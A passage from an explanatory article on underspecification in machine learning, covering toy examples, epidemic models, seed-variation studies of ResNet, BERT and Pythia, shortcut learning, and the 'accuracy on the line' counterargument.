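# Underspecification in machine learning: predictors that agree in training and diverge in deployment

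## What it means for a training pipeline to be underspecified

A training pipeline is underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on the standard test but behave differently once the data change. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) gave the problem this name and argued that it is a key reason why models that test well behave badly in real use. Researchers still disagree about how large the problem is and how to remove it.

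A simple algebraic example is the equation s + t = 10, which has two unknowns and infinitely many solutions. A computer program will still return one of them, perhaps s = 5 and t = 5 because its programmers designed it to favor small numbers. The choice doesn't matter to someone who needs only the sum, but someone who later needs s − t gets 0 from (5, 5) and 10 from (10, 0), and the equation provides no basis for choosing between them. A second equation helps only if it adds information. Adding 3s + t = 20 leaves one solution, but adding 2s + 2t = 20 rules out none because it is just the first equation doubled.

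Training a model resembles solving a system of equations in which each training example is an equation and the model's adjustable numbers, its weights, are the unknowns. D'Amour (2021) points out in *Revisiting Rashomon* that the most successful models in fields like vision and language are neural networks with more weights than they need to fit the data. More than one setting of the weights will therefore usually fit.

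### Predictors, pipelines and the near-optimal set

A predictor is a trained model viewed purely as a function that maps an input x to an output f(x). The pipeline is the procedure that produces and checks the predictor. It includes the data, the architecture (the layout of the network), the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and the random seed (a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples). Changing only the seed usually produces a different predictor.

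To compare predictors, practitioners need a score. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake, for instance the square of the gap between f(x) and the correct label y. The risk of a predictor is its average loss over the distribution P that the training examples come from:

R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Nobody can compute this exactly, because nobody has all of P. Practitioners estimate it with held-out evaluation, in which they set some examples aside at random, train on the rest, and measure the average loss on the held-out examples. The field relies heavily on this test because a model that has only memorised its training data fails it.

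However, the held-out examples also come from P. If the deployment data follow a different distribution Q (a distribution shift), a low R_P no longer guarantees a low R_Q. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

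Now take every predictor that the pipeline could return and keep those whose risk is within a small tolerance ε of the lowest. The result is the near-optimal set:

F* = {f : R_P(f) ≤ R_min + ε}

There is no universal value for ε. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), which works with a closely related set, leaves the tolerance to the application. The size of the test set also matters. With 10,000 held-out examples and an error rate of 10%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, so a lead of 0.1 points is usually weak evidence that one predictor is better.

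A pipeline is underspecified when F* holds predictors that behave differently outside P. The definition refers to behaviour rather than weights because two networks with different weights may compute the same function, in which case it doesn't matter which one is deployed. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe the problem as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. For example, a hospital wants a classifier that works with next year's scanner, but its pipeline may enforce only accuracy on scans from this year's scanner.

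### Two features that agree in training

A model with two weights is enough to show the whole effect. Let each input have two features, x1 and x2, each with mean 0 and variance 1. In training both features always equal the label y. Consider the predictors

f(x) = a·x1 + (1 − a)·x2

where a is the share of the weight on x1. Because x1 = x2 = y in every training example, f(x) = y whatever the value of a. Every one of these predictors has zero error in training and zero error in held-out evaluation, so they all belong to F*, even with ε = 0.

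In deployment the label still equals x1, but x2 is now independent of it. The error on one example is

y − f(x) = x1 − a·x1 − (1 − a)·x2 = (1 − a)(x1 − x2)

Since x1 and x2 are independent with variance 1, the average of (x1 − x2)² is 2. The expected squared error is therefore 2(1 − a)². It is 0 at a = 1, 0.5 at a = 0.5 and 2 at a = 0. A predictor that always answered 0 would have an error of 1, half that of the predictor that relies on x2 alone.

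With plain gradient descent, the value of a that training returns depends on the weights' starting values. Gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the two weights start at c1 and c2. The two features are identical in training, so every step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at c1 − c2. Training stops when the weights add up to 1, so a = (1 + c1 − c2)/2.

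If both weights start at zero, training gives a = 0.5. Starting weights of 0.3 and −0.3 give a = 0.8 and a deployment error of 0.08. Swapping them gives a = 0.2 and an error of 1.28, sixteen times as large. If the seed sets the starting weights, it therefore determines the deployment error. A million more examples from the training distribution would not change this, because each gives the same equation, that the weights sum to 1.

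Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) state the general lesson in *Predicting is not Understanding* that performance on the training distribution cannot be used to choose a model for other distributions without further assumptions. In the example, the further assumption would be that x1 is the feature to trust.

### Structural failure and underspecified failure

Models also fail under distribution shift for an older and better-known reason. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish it from underspecification, and the same toy model shows why. Suppose that x1 equals the label plus independent noise with variance 0.1, in both training and deployment. As before, x2 equals the label exactly in training and is unrelated to it in deployment. The training error becomes 0.1a² and the deployment error 2(1 − a)² + 0.1a².

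| Weight a on x1 | Training error, x1 exact | Deployment error, x1 exact | Training error, x1 noisy | Deployment error, x1 noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.525 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With noise in x1, a = 0 is the single best solution in training and the worst of the three in deployment. The feature x2 is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in training but not in the situations that matter later. The best predictor on the training distribution has to use x2, which makes this a structural failure. Held-out evaluation clearly separates the predictors but ranks them in the wrong order, and choosing the one that works in deployment means accepting a higher training error.

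The failure is due to underspecification when x1 is exact. In that case, F* contains a predictor that works in both settings, and choosing it would not lower training accuracy, but the evaluation provides no basis for choosing it.

Surgical ink in photographs of skin lesions is a standard example of a structural failure. Surgeons mark suspicious lesions with violet ink, so a collection of skin photographs may show ink more often next to melanomas than next to harmless moles. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) measured the effect of ink on a neural network approved in Europe as a medical device. The researchers photographed the same 130 lesions, 107 of them benign, with and without ink. The network correctly classified 84.1% of the benign lesions as benign without ink but 45.8% with it, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58. When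 the researchers cropped the ink out of the pictures, the network classified 97.2% of the benign lesions correctly.

There is little doubt that the network reacted to ink. It is less certain that the training data explains why, since the study says only that a predominance of ink in the melanoma images "may have induced" the association. Whether the failure was structural depends on whether ink added information about the diagnosis that the lesion itself did not supply. If it did, the best predictor on the training distribution had to use the ink, and the failure was structural. If the lesion was already sufficient, a predictor that ignored ink would have scored just as well, and the failure was one of underspecification. Real failures will often be partly structural and partly due to underspecification.

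Retraining with several random seeds can reveal underspecification, since variation among the resulting predictors shows that the pipeline does not determine a single solution. But a pipeline may be underspecified even if the predictors don't vary. A learner can have an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and a strong bias may lead to the same shortcut on every run.

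### The missing cases

The training data in the first example contain no input where x1 and x2 differ. Such an input would be a distinguishing case, one on which the intended solution and a rival give different outputs. Without distinguishing cases, scoring cannot separate the candidates.

Statisticians who estimate treatment effects call this difficulty a violation of positivity. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, define positivity as the assumption that an action has a non-zero probability for every combination of confounding variables found in a population. Suppose that doctors give a drug to all severely ill patients and to nobody else. Because severity and treatment always occur together, nobody can tell from the records how much of the outcome is due to the drug, however many patients the records cover. That would require data on severely ill patients who did not take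 the drug or mildly ill patients who did. In the toy model, x1 corresponds to severity and x2 to the drug.

Epidemiologists distinguish two reasons a combination may be missing from data. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* calls non-positivity random when the combination is possible but happens to be absent, and deterministic when it cannot occur, as with a hysterectomy in a biological male. A larger collection of photographs may well include a cow on a beach, but no collection, whatever its size, can include a scan from a machine that no one has built yet.

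Positivity is also easier to check in a table than in a photograph. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* points out that positivity is testable, since an analyst can look for groups in which nobody received the treatment. That works when the variables are columns in a table. In a photograph, the relevant variables might be grass, lighting or fur texture, and someone has to think of them before checking whether they ever vary independently. D'Amour himself calls the analogy with causal inference "inexact".

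### Rashomon sets, predictive multiplicity and shortcuts

Researchers knew that many models can fit the same data equally well long before they called this underspecification. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. He trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, each time from new random weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. D'Amour admits he noticed only after finishing his own large study that Breiman had already run a small version of it.

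Breiman was mainly worried about explanation. If several equations with different variables predict equally well, a statistician shouldn't conclude from just one of them which variables matter. His partial remedy was to average many models, but D'Amour objects that an average of contradictory models rarely gives the right answer. The toy model supports D'Amour's objection. Averaging the predictors with a = 1 and a = 0 gives the predictor with a = 0.5, which is better than one of them but worse than the other.

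Later researchers call the collection of models with near-optimal performance a "Rashomon set". F* is a Rashomon set restricted to the models that one pipeline can return. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) notes that researchers can define a Rashomon set relative to a model class, a dataset and a loss function, and that changing the random seed is one way to produce its members.

Predictive multiplicity is a narrower idea. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, say that a problem has it when competing models give conflicting predictions for people in the training data. In a well-known dataset on whether defendants reoffend, they found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but contradicted it on over 17% of individuals. They also proved that the share of conflicts cannot exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, because when two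 yes-or-no classifiers disagree about a person, one of them must be wrong. That sum is at most 2R + ε, where R is the best model's error rate and ε is the most by which a competing model's error rate may exceed it.

Underspecification differs from predictive multiplicity in this respect. In the two-feature example, all the predictors are perfect in training and agree on every training input, yet their deployment errors range from 0 to 2. A more accurate model limits the possible conflicts on the training data but doesn't guarantee agreement elsewhere. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a systematic review, favours a broader definition of multiplicity that covers any difference in behaviour across the Rashomon set with real-world consequences, and underspecification fits that definition.

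Shortcut learning describes what a wrongly chosen predictor relies on. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. Shape, location, or a count of white pixels could each separate the two classes, since the moons were smaller. The network used location, so it did very well on held-out pictures but fell to random guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because its design makes it largely insensitive to an object's position. So the architecture can determine which predictor is learned when the data allow several. A shortcut can arise in either sort of failure, depending on whether a predictor without it would have scored just as well.

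Geirhos and colleagues wrote in 2020 that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude, and that data "rarely constrains a model sufficiently". In the toy model, however, adding one training example with x1 = 1, x2 = −1 and label 1 rules out every predictor except a = 1, because all the others make an error on it. A million more ordinary examples could not do this. Images and texts have far more than two features, though, and an example that separates one pair of features may not separate others. It is therefore unclear whether wider training data, with more kinds of examples and more features that vary independently, would settle which predictor the pipeline returns. The same uncertainty applies to agents trained by reward, which may learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training (goal misgeneralisation).

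## The case that chance decides between equally good predictors

The main evidence for underspecification comes from the study that named it, by D'Amour and colleagues (preprint 2020, journal version 2022). They began with models simple enough to analyse on paper, then retrained the kinds of deep network that practitioners use for photographs, text and medical records. In each case, they took predictors with nearly equal held-out scores and compared them on tests of some other behaviour. They concluded that choices with no practical meaning, such as the random seed, often decide which behaviour the user gets.

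### Forecasting an epidemic from its first weeks

Their opening example is a standard model of an epidemic, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Two numbers govern it. The transmission rate β is the average number of people whom one infected person infects per day while everyone else is still susceptible. The duration D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. If s and i are the susceptible and infected shares of the population, then

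ds/dt = −β·s·i

di/dt = β·s·i − i/D

At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the second equation becomes di/dt = (β − 1/D)·i. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Someone who fits the model to the first few weeks of case counts can therefore learn this difference, but not β and D separately.

Suppose β = 0.3 and D = 10, so that people infect others slowly but for a long time. The growth rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 a day. With β = 0.7 and D = 2, people infect others quickly but recover after two days, and the growth rate is again 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 a day. In both epidemics, infections double about every three and a half days, so the early case counts look the same.

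The forecasts separate once the epidemic starts to run out of susceptible people. Dividing the second equation by the first gives di/ds = −1 + 1/(βD·s), and integrating from the start of the epidemic, where s is about 1 and i about 0, gives

i = 1 − s + ln(s)/(βD)

Infections peak when new infections exactly balance recoveries, which happens at s = 1/(βD). Substituting this value gives the share of the population infected at the peak:

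i_max = 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD)

The table applies the formula to four pairs of values that all produce the same early growth.

| β | D (days) | Early growth per day | βD | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 4.5% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.2 | 2 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 3 | 30% |
| 0.25 | 20 | 0.2 | 5 | 48% |

In a city of a million people, the pair with D = 2 predicts 45,000 people infected at the same time, and the pair with D = 10 predicts 300,000. A hospital would prepare very different numbers of beds depending on which pair it used.

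Later data would eventually distinguish between the values of D, but slowly. When 1% of the population has caught the disease, the growth rates are 0.197 for D = 10 and 0.193 for D = 2, a gap that ordinary noise in case counts would hide. At 10% they are 0.17 and 0.13, a difference that is easier to detect, but by then the forecast is less useful. Meanwhile, the fitting program still returns an answer. D'Amour and colleagues showed that this answer depends on the value of D where the program starts its search, so the predicted peak largely reflects a setting the modeller may never have considered. Information other than case counts, such as how long individual patients stay infectious, would determine D and therefore β.

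### Random features and genetic scores

A model with two unknowns might seem too simple to tell us much about neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues therefore also analysed a random-feature model, a simplified network that mathematicians can study exactly:

f(x) = w1·σ(v1·x) + w2·σ(v2·x) + … + wN·σ(vN·x)

Here σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The program draws the vectors v1 to vN at random, and training adjusts only the output weights w1 to wN. Two such models can use the same training data and differ only in their random draws. When the models are large, their held-out errors are almost identical.

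The researchers then shifted the average of the inputs slightly, in a direction chosen to harm one of the two models. This tripled that model's error and barely changed the other's. An intuitive explanation is that the training data leave part of each model's sensitivity unconstrained, and the random draws determine that part. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are usually close to perpendicular, so a shift along the direction that most disturbs one model hardly disturbs the other.

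This shows that such shifts exist even when held-out evaluation can't distinguish the twins. It doesn't show that they are common, because the researchers picked the direction after looking at the model they meant it to harm. A new camera or a new group of patients would not be chosen to harm a particular model.

The genetic example uses a shift that occurs in practice. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Variants that lie close together on the genome are often inherited together, so within one population a variant can stand in for its neighbours with little loss of accuracy. But these patterns of inheritance differ between populations, so a variant that is a good stand-in in one population may be a poor one in another. The toy model's two features were related in the same way.

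D'Amour and colleagues used data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to build 1,000 genetic scores for pressure inside the eye, a risk factor for glaucoma. The scores differed only in which genetic variant represented each group of correlated variants. The researchers fitted the scores to British participants, then tested them on other British participants and on non-British participants. How the scores ranked in one test group was only weakly related to how they ranked in the other. The rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order in both groups and 0 would mean no relation.

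This is partly unsurprising, because if 1,000 scores perform almost equally well on British participants, their ranking on that group is largely accidental and cannot predict much. A developer who follows the usual practice picks the top-ranked score, which for non-British patients is close to picking one at random. The scores are linear models, so the problem can arise even when models are neither large nor nonlinear.

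### Retraining a deep network to expose the ambiguity

Nobody can write down the near-optimal set of a deep network, so the researchers sampled from it. They trained the same network many times with only small changes to the pipeline, usually just the seed, and confirmed that the resulting predictors had practically equal held-out scores. They then ran stress tests, which check required behaviour that held-out evaluation does not. Depending on the application, a stress test might use data from a new source, compare accuracy between groups of people, or change an input detail that shouldn't affect the output.

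Some variation will always appear, so the researchers asked whether it was large compared with the variation in held-out scores. They also asked whether it was unpredictable from those scores, because if the predictor with the best held-out score also performed best under stress, a developer could simply deploy that one. Finally, they looked for signs that the variation was systematic, meaning that the predictors had learned different ways of solving the task and weren't just making different random errors.

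Varying only the random seed can understate the problem, because an inductive bias may keep every training run away from other predictors with equal scores. D'Amour, Heller and their colleagues report that small changes led to substantial variation in every domain they tested. They chose the domains and the stress tests, though, so the result doesn't establish what share of all deployed pipelines has the problem.

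### Photographs and medical images

The clearest results come from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On strongly pixelated versions of the pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about 22 times as large.

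If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically differ by about half a point on the standard test and about 11 points on the pixelated pictures. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the 11-point gap, although critics have argued that seed variation is often mostly sampling noise. The test has 50,000 pictures, so at 19.7% accuracy the sampling error is only about 0.2 points.

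A copy that coped well with pixelation did not necessarily cope well with changes in contrast, motion blur or brightness, so no seed produced a generally robust classifier. This suggests that the training data left several properties of the classifier undetermined, and that each run produced its own combination of them.

Underspecification explains why equally trained copies differ in accuracy on pixelated pictures, but it is much less clear that it explains why their average accuracy fell from 75.9% to 19.7%. Every copy did badly on these pictures, so choosing the best seed would have recovered only a small part of the loss.

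Pretraining on more data did not remove the variation. The team also examined 30 BiT models, which are larger image classifiers pretrained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images. All 30 started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the seed for fine-tuning, the shorter stage in which training continues on data for a particular task. D'Amour and Heller report a pattern similar to that of the smaller networks. The experiment did not measure how much the models would differ if pretraining were repeated too.

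Two medical pipelines gave weaker but more practically relevant evidence. One detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The researchers tested its predictors on images from several types of camera, including one absent from the training data. Performance on that camera varied more between predictors than their standard scores suggested. A clinic using that camera could therefore get a better or worse system depending on a random seed that the developer had no reason to prefer.

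The other pipeline identifies common skin conditions in photographs. Its overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but its accuracy within individual skin types appeared to vary more. The p-values were weak, so much of this variation may be due to chance differences between small samples. The skin types are also uncertain because trained laypeople estimated them from old photographs. The retinal result is better evidence of underspecification than this one.

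Both were research pipelines, and the team deliberately validated them only on randomly held-out images. Developers of medical products must normally meet further requirements, including tests on data from other sites, and some of these would have exposed the differences.

### Text and patient records

For text, the researchers used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They pretrained it with five different seeds and fine-tuned each version with 20 more, which gave 100 predictors for each task. In one stress test, they checked whether the predictors relied on associations between gender and occupation, for instance by treating a sentence about a nurse as more similar to one about a woman than to one about a man. They compared the strength of these associations with the actual proportion of women in each occupation.

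Across predictors with nearly equal accuracy, the correlation ranged from about 0.3 to about 0.7, which corresponds to a range of about 9% to 49% in shared variance. Someone who tested only one predictor could conclude that BERT relies little or heavily on occupational stereotypes, depending on the seed. The pretraining and fine-tuning seeds both mattered. The effect of the pretraining seed has practical consequences because many developers fine-tune the same published model, and all of them inherit whatever its single pretraining run produced.

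The last application is predicting acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from hospital records. Some entries in these records describe the patient's body, such as the level of creatinine in the blood, which rises when the kidneys fail. Others reflect how the hospital works, such as the time of day at which staff order a test or which tests they order together. These can also help predict illness, because doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about. But a hospital may change its routines at any time, while the relation between creatinine and kidney function stays the same.

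The researchers trained recurrent networks, which process a record step by step, and varied the seed and the type of recurrent unit. They then changed the timing and selection of laboratory tests in the records while keeping the information most relevant to the kidneys. Models with similar held-out performance responded differently to these changes, which indicates that some depended more on hospital routine than others. Because the networks also differed in the type of recurrent unit, the seed does not explain all of the variation. The result still supports the claim about the pipeline, because the held-out scores would have given a developer no reason to prefer one unit over another.

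### One hundred BERTs

The largest differences between runs come from an earlier experiment. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of it and in the order of the training examples.

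All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard MNLI evaluation. On average, any two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples. With error rates of about 16% each, they could have disagreed on as many as 32%.

McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a dataset designed to detect models that rely on superficial rules. One such rule is that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of the same words. The rule often works, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The table gives results for sentence pairs on which this rule fails, where guessing would score 50%.

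| Why the rule fails | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive verb | 0% | 4% | 1% |

On sentences with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. A copy that scored 0% treated every swapped sentence as implied by the original. The copy that scored 66.2% had learned at least something about the difference between a subject and an object. But that score is only moderately better than guessing, so even the best run did not produce a model that reliably distinguished the two.

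All 100 copies failed on the passive verbs, with almost no variation between them. The experiment doesn't show whether this failure was structural or came from a strong inductive bias.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can produce many different models that fit the data equally well, and that small chance differences determine which one results. They also predict that copies of a model would differ even more if their pretraining varied too.

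Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) later analysed the same models in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*. They took the ten copies that did best on the sentences where the word-overlap rule fails and the ten that did worst, and built hybrid networks by joining the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another. Hybrids joined in the early layers worked almost as well as the originals. When the join was more than three quarters of the way up, hybrids of two copies from the same group still worked, but those that combined a good copy with a bad one lost considerable accuracy. The two groups apparently process sentences in much the same way until the last few layers.

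Brown and colleagues saw this using only ordinary MNLI sentences, so here the training distribution did contain evidence that the copies had learned different solutions, although their accuracy did not reveal it. However, the comparison doesn't show which group is better, and the researchers had used the HANS scores to form the two groups.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

BERT and ResNet-50 are old models, but recent studies suggest that the problem has persisted despite changes in machine learning since 2020, though few of these studies compare predictors with equal held-out scores and also stress-test them properly.

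Chak and Anderson (2026), in *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets*, deliberately searched for different predictors instead of relying on the random seed to produce them. They used METABRIC, a dataset on about 2,000 breast tumours, and a neural network that classifies tumours from their gene activity. Biologists sometimes look at which genes such a network weights most heavily, hoping to learn which genes matter in the disease. Breiman warned against this kind of inference.

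They first trained ten ordinary networks and listed the 25 most heavily weighted genes in each. The ten lists contained 65 different genes, nine of which appeared in all ten. They then trained three more networks with an added penalty for giving high weight to genes already on the lists of earlier networks in the sequence. No gene appeared on more than one of the three new lists, which together contained 75 genes. The new networks scored 82.2%, 78.2% and 80.6% on the test data, compared with an average of 80.4% for the ordinary ones.

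Of the 75 genes on the new lists, 26 also appear on the lists of the ten ordinary networks, although the study's conclusion describes the two sets of lists as entirely disjoint. The penalty had started from a different, earlier network rather than from those ten, which Chak and Anderson acknowledge was an oversight. The third network also did poorly on sparsity, meaning reliance on few genes, which the training objective rewards. Its sparsity penalty was about seven times the usual value, so it arguably doesn't belong in the near-optimal set.

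Retraining with different random seeds gave ten lists of top genes with a common core of nine, which might have persuaded a biologist that those nine genes were essential. A directed search then found networks of similar accuracy whose top genes did not overlap. This supports the view that retraining with new seeds underestimates how many solutions fit the data. But Chak and Anderson did not test the networks on patients from another source. Because the activity of different genes often rises and falls together, networks with different lists might still make much the same predictions. The ambiguity would then affect which genes appear to explain the predictions, but not the predictions themselves.

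For language models, repeating the pretraining is the more demanding test, because pretraining uses most of the computing power. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds for each of five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable weights). They found training largely stable, with consistent accuracy on common benchmarks across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both at the largest size and with sudden jumps in the training loss.

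Stable scores across seeds sometimes reassure engineers, who want to know whether a training run will succeed. They are less informative about underspecification, since underspecified models should also have stable scores on ordinary tests. When van der Wal and colleagues compared individual answers, models trained with different seeds agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's κ of about 0.5 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Models with the same accuracy were thus often right about different questions. Some of this disagreement surely comes from guessing, since many of the questions are hard for small models.

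Results on their tests of gender bias varied much more from seed to seed. D'Amour and colleagues took similar variation in BERT as a sign that the models had learned different associations. Van der Wal and colleagues instead suspect that the benchmarks cause it, since some are small or contain poor questions. Both explanations could be true, and telling them apart would require a larger set of better questions.

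*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly with the seed in larger models, which had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Accuracy still varied substantially when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. One benchmark was relatively stable. The models' average ability to predict Wikipedia text was too, so a developer who monitored only that ability would have missed most of the differences.

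Fine-tuning can still be as unpredictable as it was for BERT. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only the seed and kept the same data, recipe and number of steps. The main benchmark had 1,000 questions and a sampling error of ±3.4 percentage points, but the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. Since their scores differed, these runs don't meet the condition of equal held-out performance, but they do show that a single run is a poor basis for deciding whether one training method is better than another.

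The closest recent equivalent to the hundred BERTs uses an artificial world. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained a small language model 278 times, varying only the starting weights and the data order. The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. It did not include the cities' coordinates, so the model had to infer their arrangement from the statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task, giving the angle between two lines that each connect a pair of cities. In fine-tuning, the four cities were either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world. The stress test mixed cities from both groups.

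All 278 models ended pretraining with losses within 5% of one another, yet their accuracy on the mixed cities ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 models reached 0.30, and 216 scored no higher than the range expected from chance. Picking a model by its pretraining loss would have helped little, since the 27 models with the lowest loss included two of those 15, about as many as a random selection would contain. Accuracy on unmixed cities was also a poor guide, since models that failed the stress test often did well on unmixed cities. The fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than the pretraining seed, which fits McCoy and colleagues' prediction that repeating the pretraining would increase the variation.

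Unlike the earlier studies, Yang and Park tested what causes the difference. They trained two models that did badly on the mixed cities to imitate one that did well. Imitating its outputs made the models agree with it more often but left their accuracy at 0.07 after fine-tuning. When they instead imitated its internal representation of the cities, accuracy rose to 0.28 and 0.27. The models therefore differed in a way that barely showed in their outputs on the pretraining text and mattered only when they had to learn a new task.

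The setting is small and artificial. A 5% band of losses is also wider than the differences between the ResNet-50 copies, although the variation persisted when Yang and Park compared models with more closely matched losses. They repeated only the imitation experiment on real language models. In Pythia with 160 million parameters, copying a strong seed's representation into a weak seed raised accuracy on a two-step reasoning test from 0.256 to 0.403. Pythia with 410 million parameters gave similar results in most settings.

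Larger models trained with different random seeds may be more alike than smaller ones. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much next-token probabilities differ between models trained with different seeds in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply. The larger models then slowly converged again, and did so faster as size increased, but the smaller ones never did. If the trend continues up to the size of current commercial systems, some of the variation seen in small models would shrink.

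However, Fehlauer and colleagues found that this convergence was faster and more reliable for frequent tokens and function words such as "the" and "of" than for rare tokens and content words. An average over ordinary text gives most weight to common cases, so two models can nearly agree on average but still differ on unusual inputs, where the training data constrain them least. Testing this on larger models is expensive. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because of the computing cost, and they mention a set of ten models with seven billion parameters each whose intermediate versions remain unavailable to other researchers.

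## The case that the ambiguity is smaller than it looks

D'Amour and colleagues chose their own stress tests, and McCoy and colleagues used a dataset built to expose a particular weakness. A critic can fairly ask how much equally accurate models differ on data that nobody picked to reveal differences. There are three main reasons to expect smaller differences there. Held-out accuracy often predicts accuracy on other data, some of the variation between seeds is measurement noise, and a learner's inductive bias may determine which predictor it learns when several fit the data equally well.

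### Accuracy on the line

The broadest evidence that held-out accuracy carries over to shifted data comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which covered more than 3,000 trained models. The researchers trained many kinds of image classifier, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and tested each on held-out pictures and on pictures from a shifted distribution. They then plotted each model's two accuracies as one point on a graph.

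Both axes used the probit scale, Φ⁻¹, which is the inverse of the standard normal distribution's cumulative distribution function. It converts an accuracy of 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 97.7% to about 2, so one percentage point spans more of the axis near 100% than near 50%. On this scale, the points often lay almost exactly on a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

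| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | New photographs collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs taken from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | New photographs collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
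| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Models usually lost accuracy under shift, but by a predictable amount. In the cases Miller and colleagues checked, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy on the shifted data. Where such a trend holds, a developer who picks the model with the best held-out accuracy also gets roughly the best model for the shifted data.

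Their explanation uses a simple model. Suppose the label y is 1 or −1, and the inputs of each class follow a bell curve in d dimensions with centre yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier answers with the sign of w·x, where w has length 1, and its accuracy is Φ(w·μ/σ). Now let a shift multiply μ by α, multiply σ by γ, and add a displacement β in a random direction Δ. Substituting the new values gives

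Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + (β/γσ)·(w·Δ)

The first term on the right is the same straight line for every classifier. The second varies between classifiers, but w·Δ is typically only about 1/√d, because two random directions in many dimensions are almost perpendicular. With the values from a simulation by Miller and colleagues (d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ ≈ 0.032), a classifier with 95% held-out accuracy scores about 87.5% under shift, give or take one point.

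The same geometry explains the random-feature result of D'Amour and colleagues, who chose the direction of the shift after looking at the model. If Δ points directly against w, a displacement only 3% as long lowers the 87.5% to about 75%. The two results are consistent, and the disagreement is about which kind of shift is more common. A real shift, such as a new hospital scanner, isn't in a random direction either, because it changes features that a model may have used as shortcuts.

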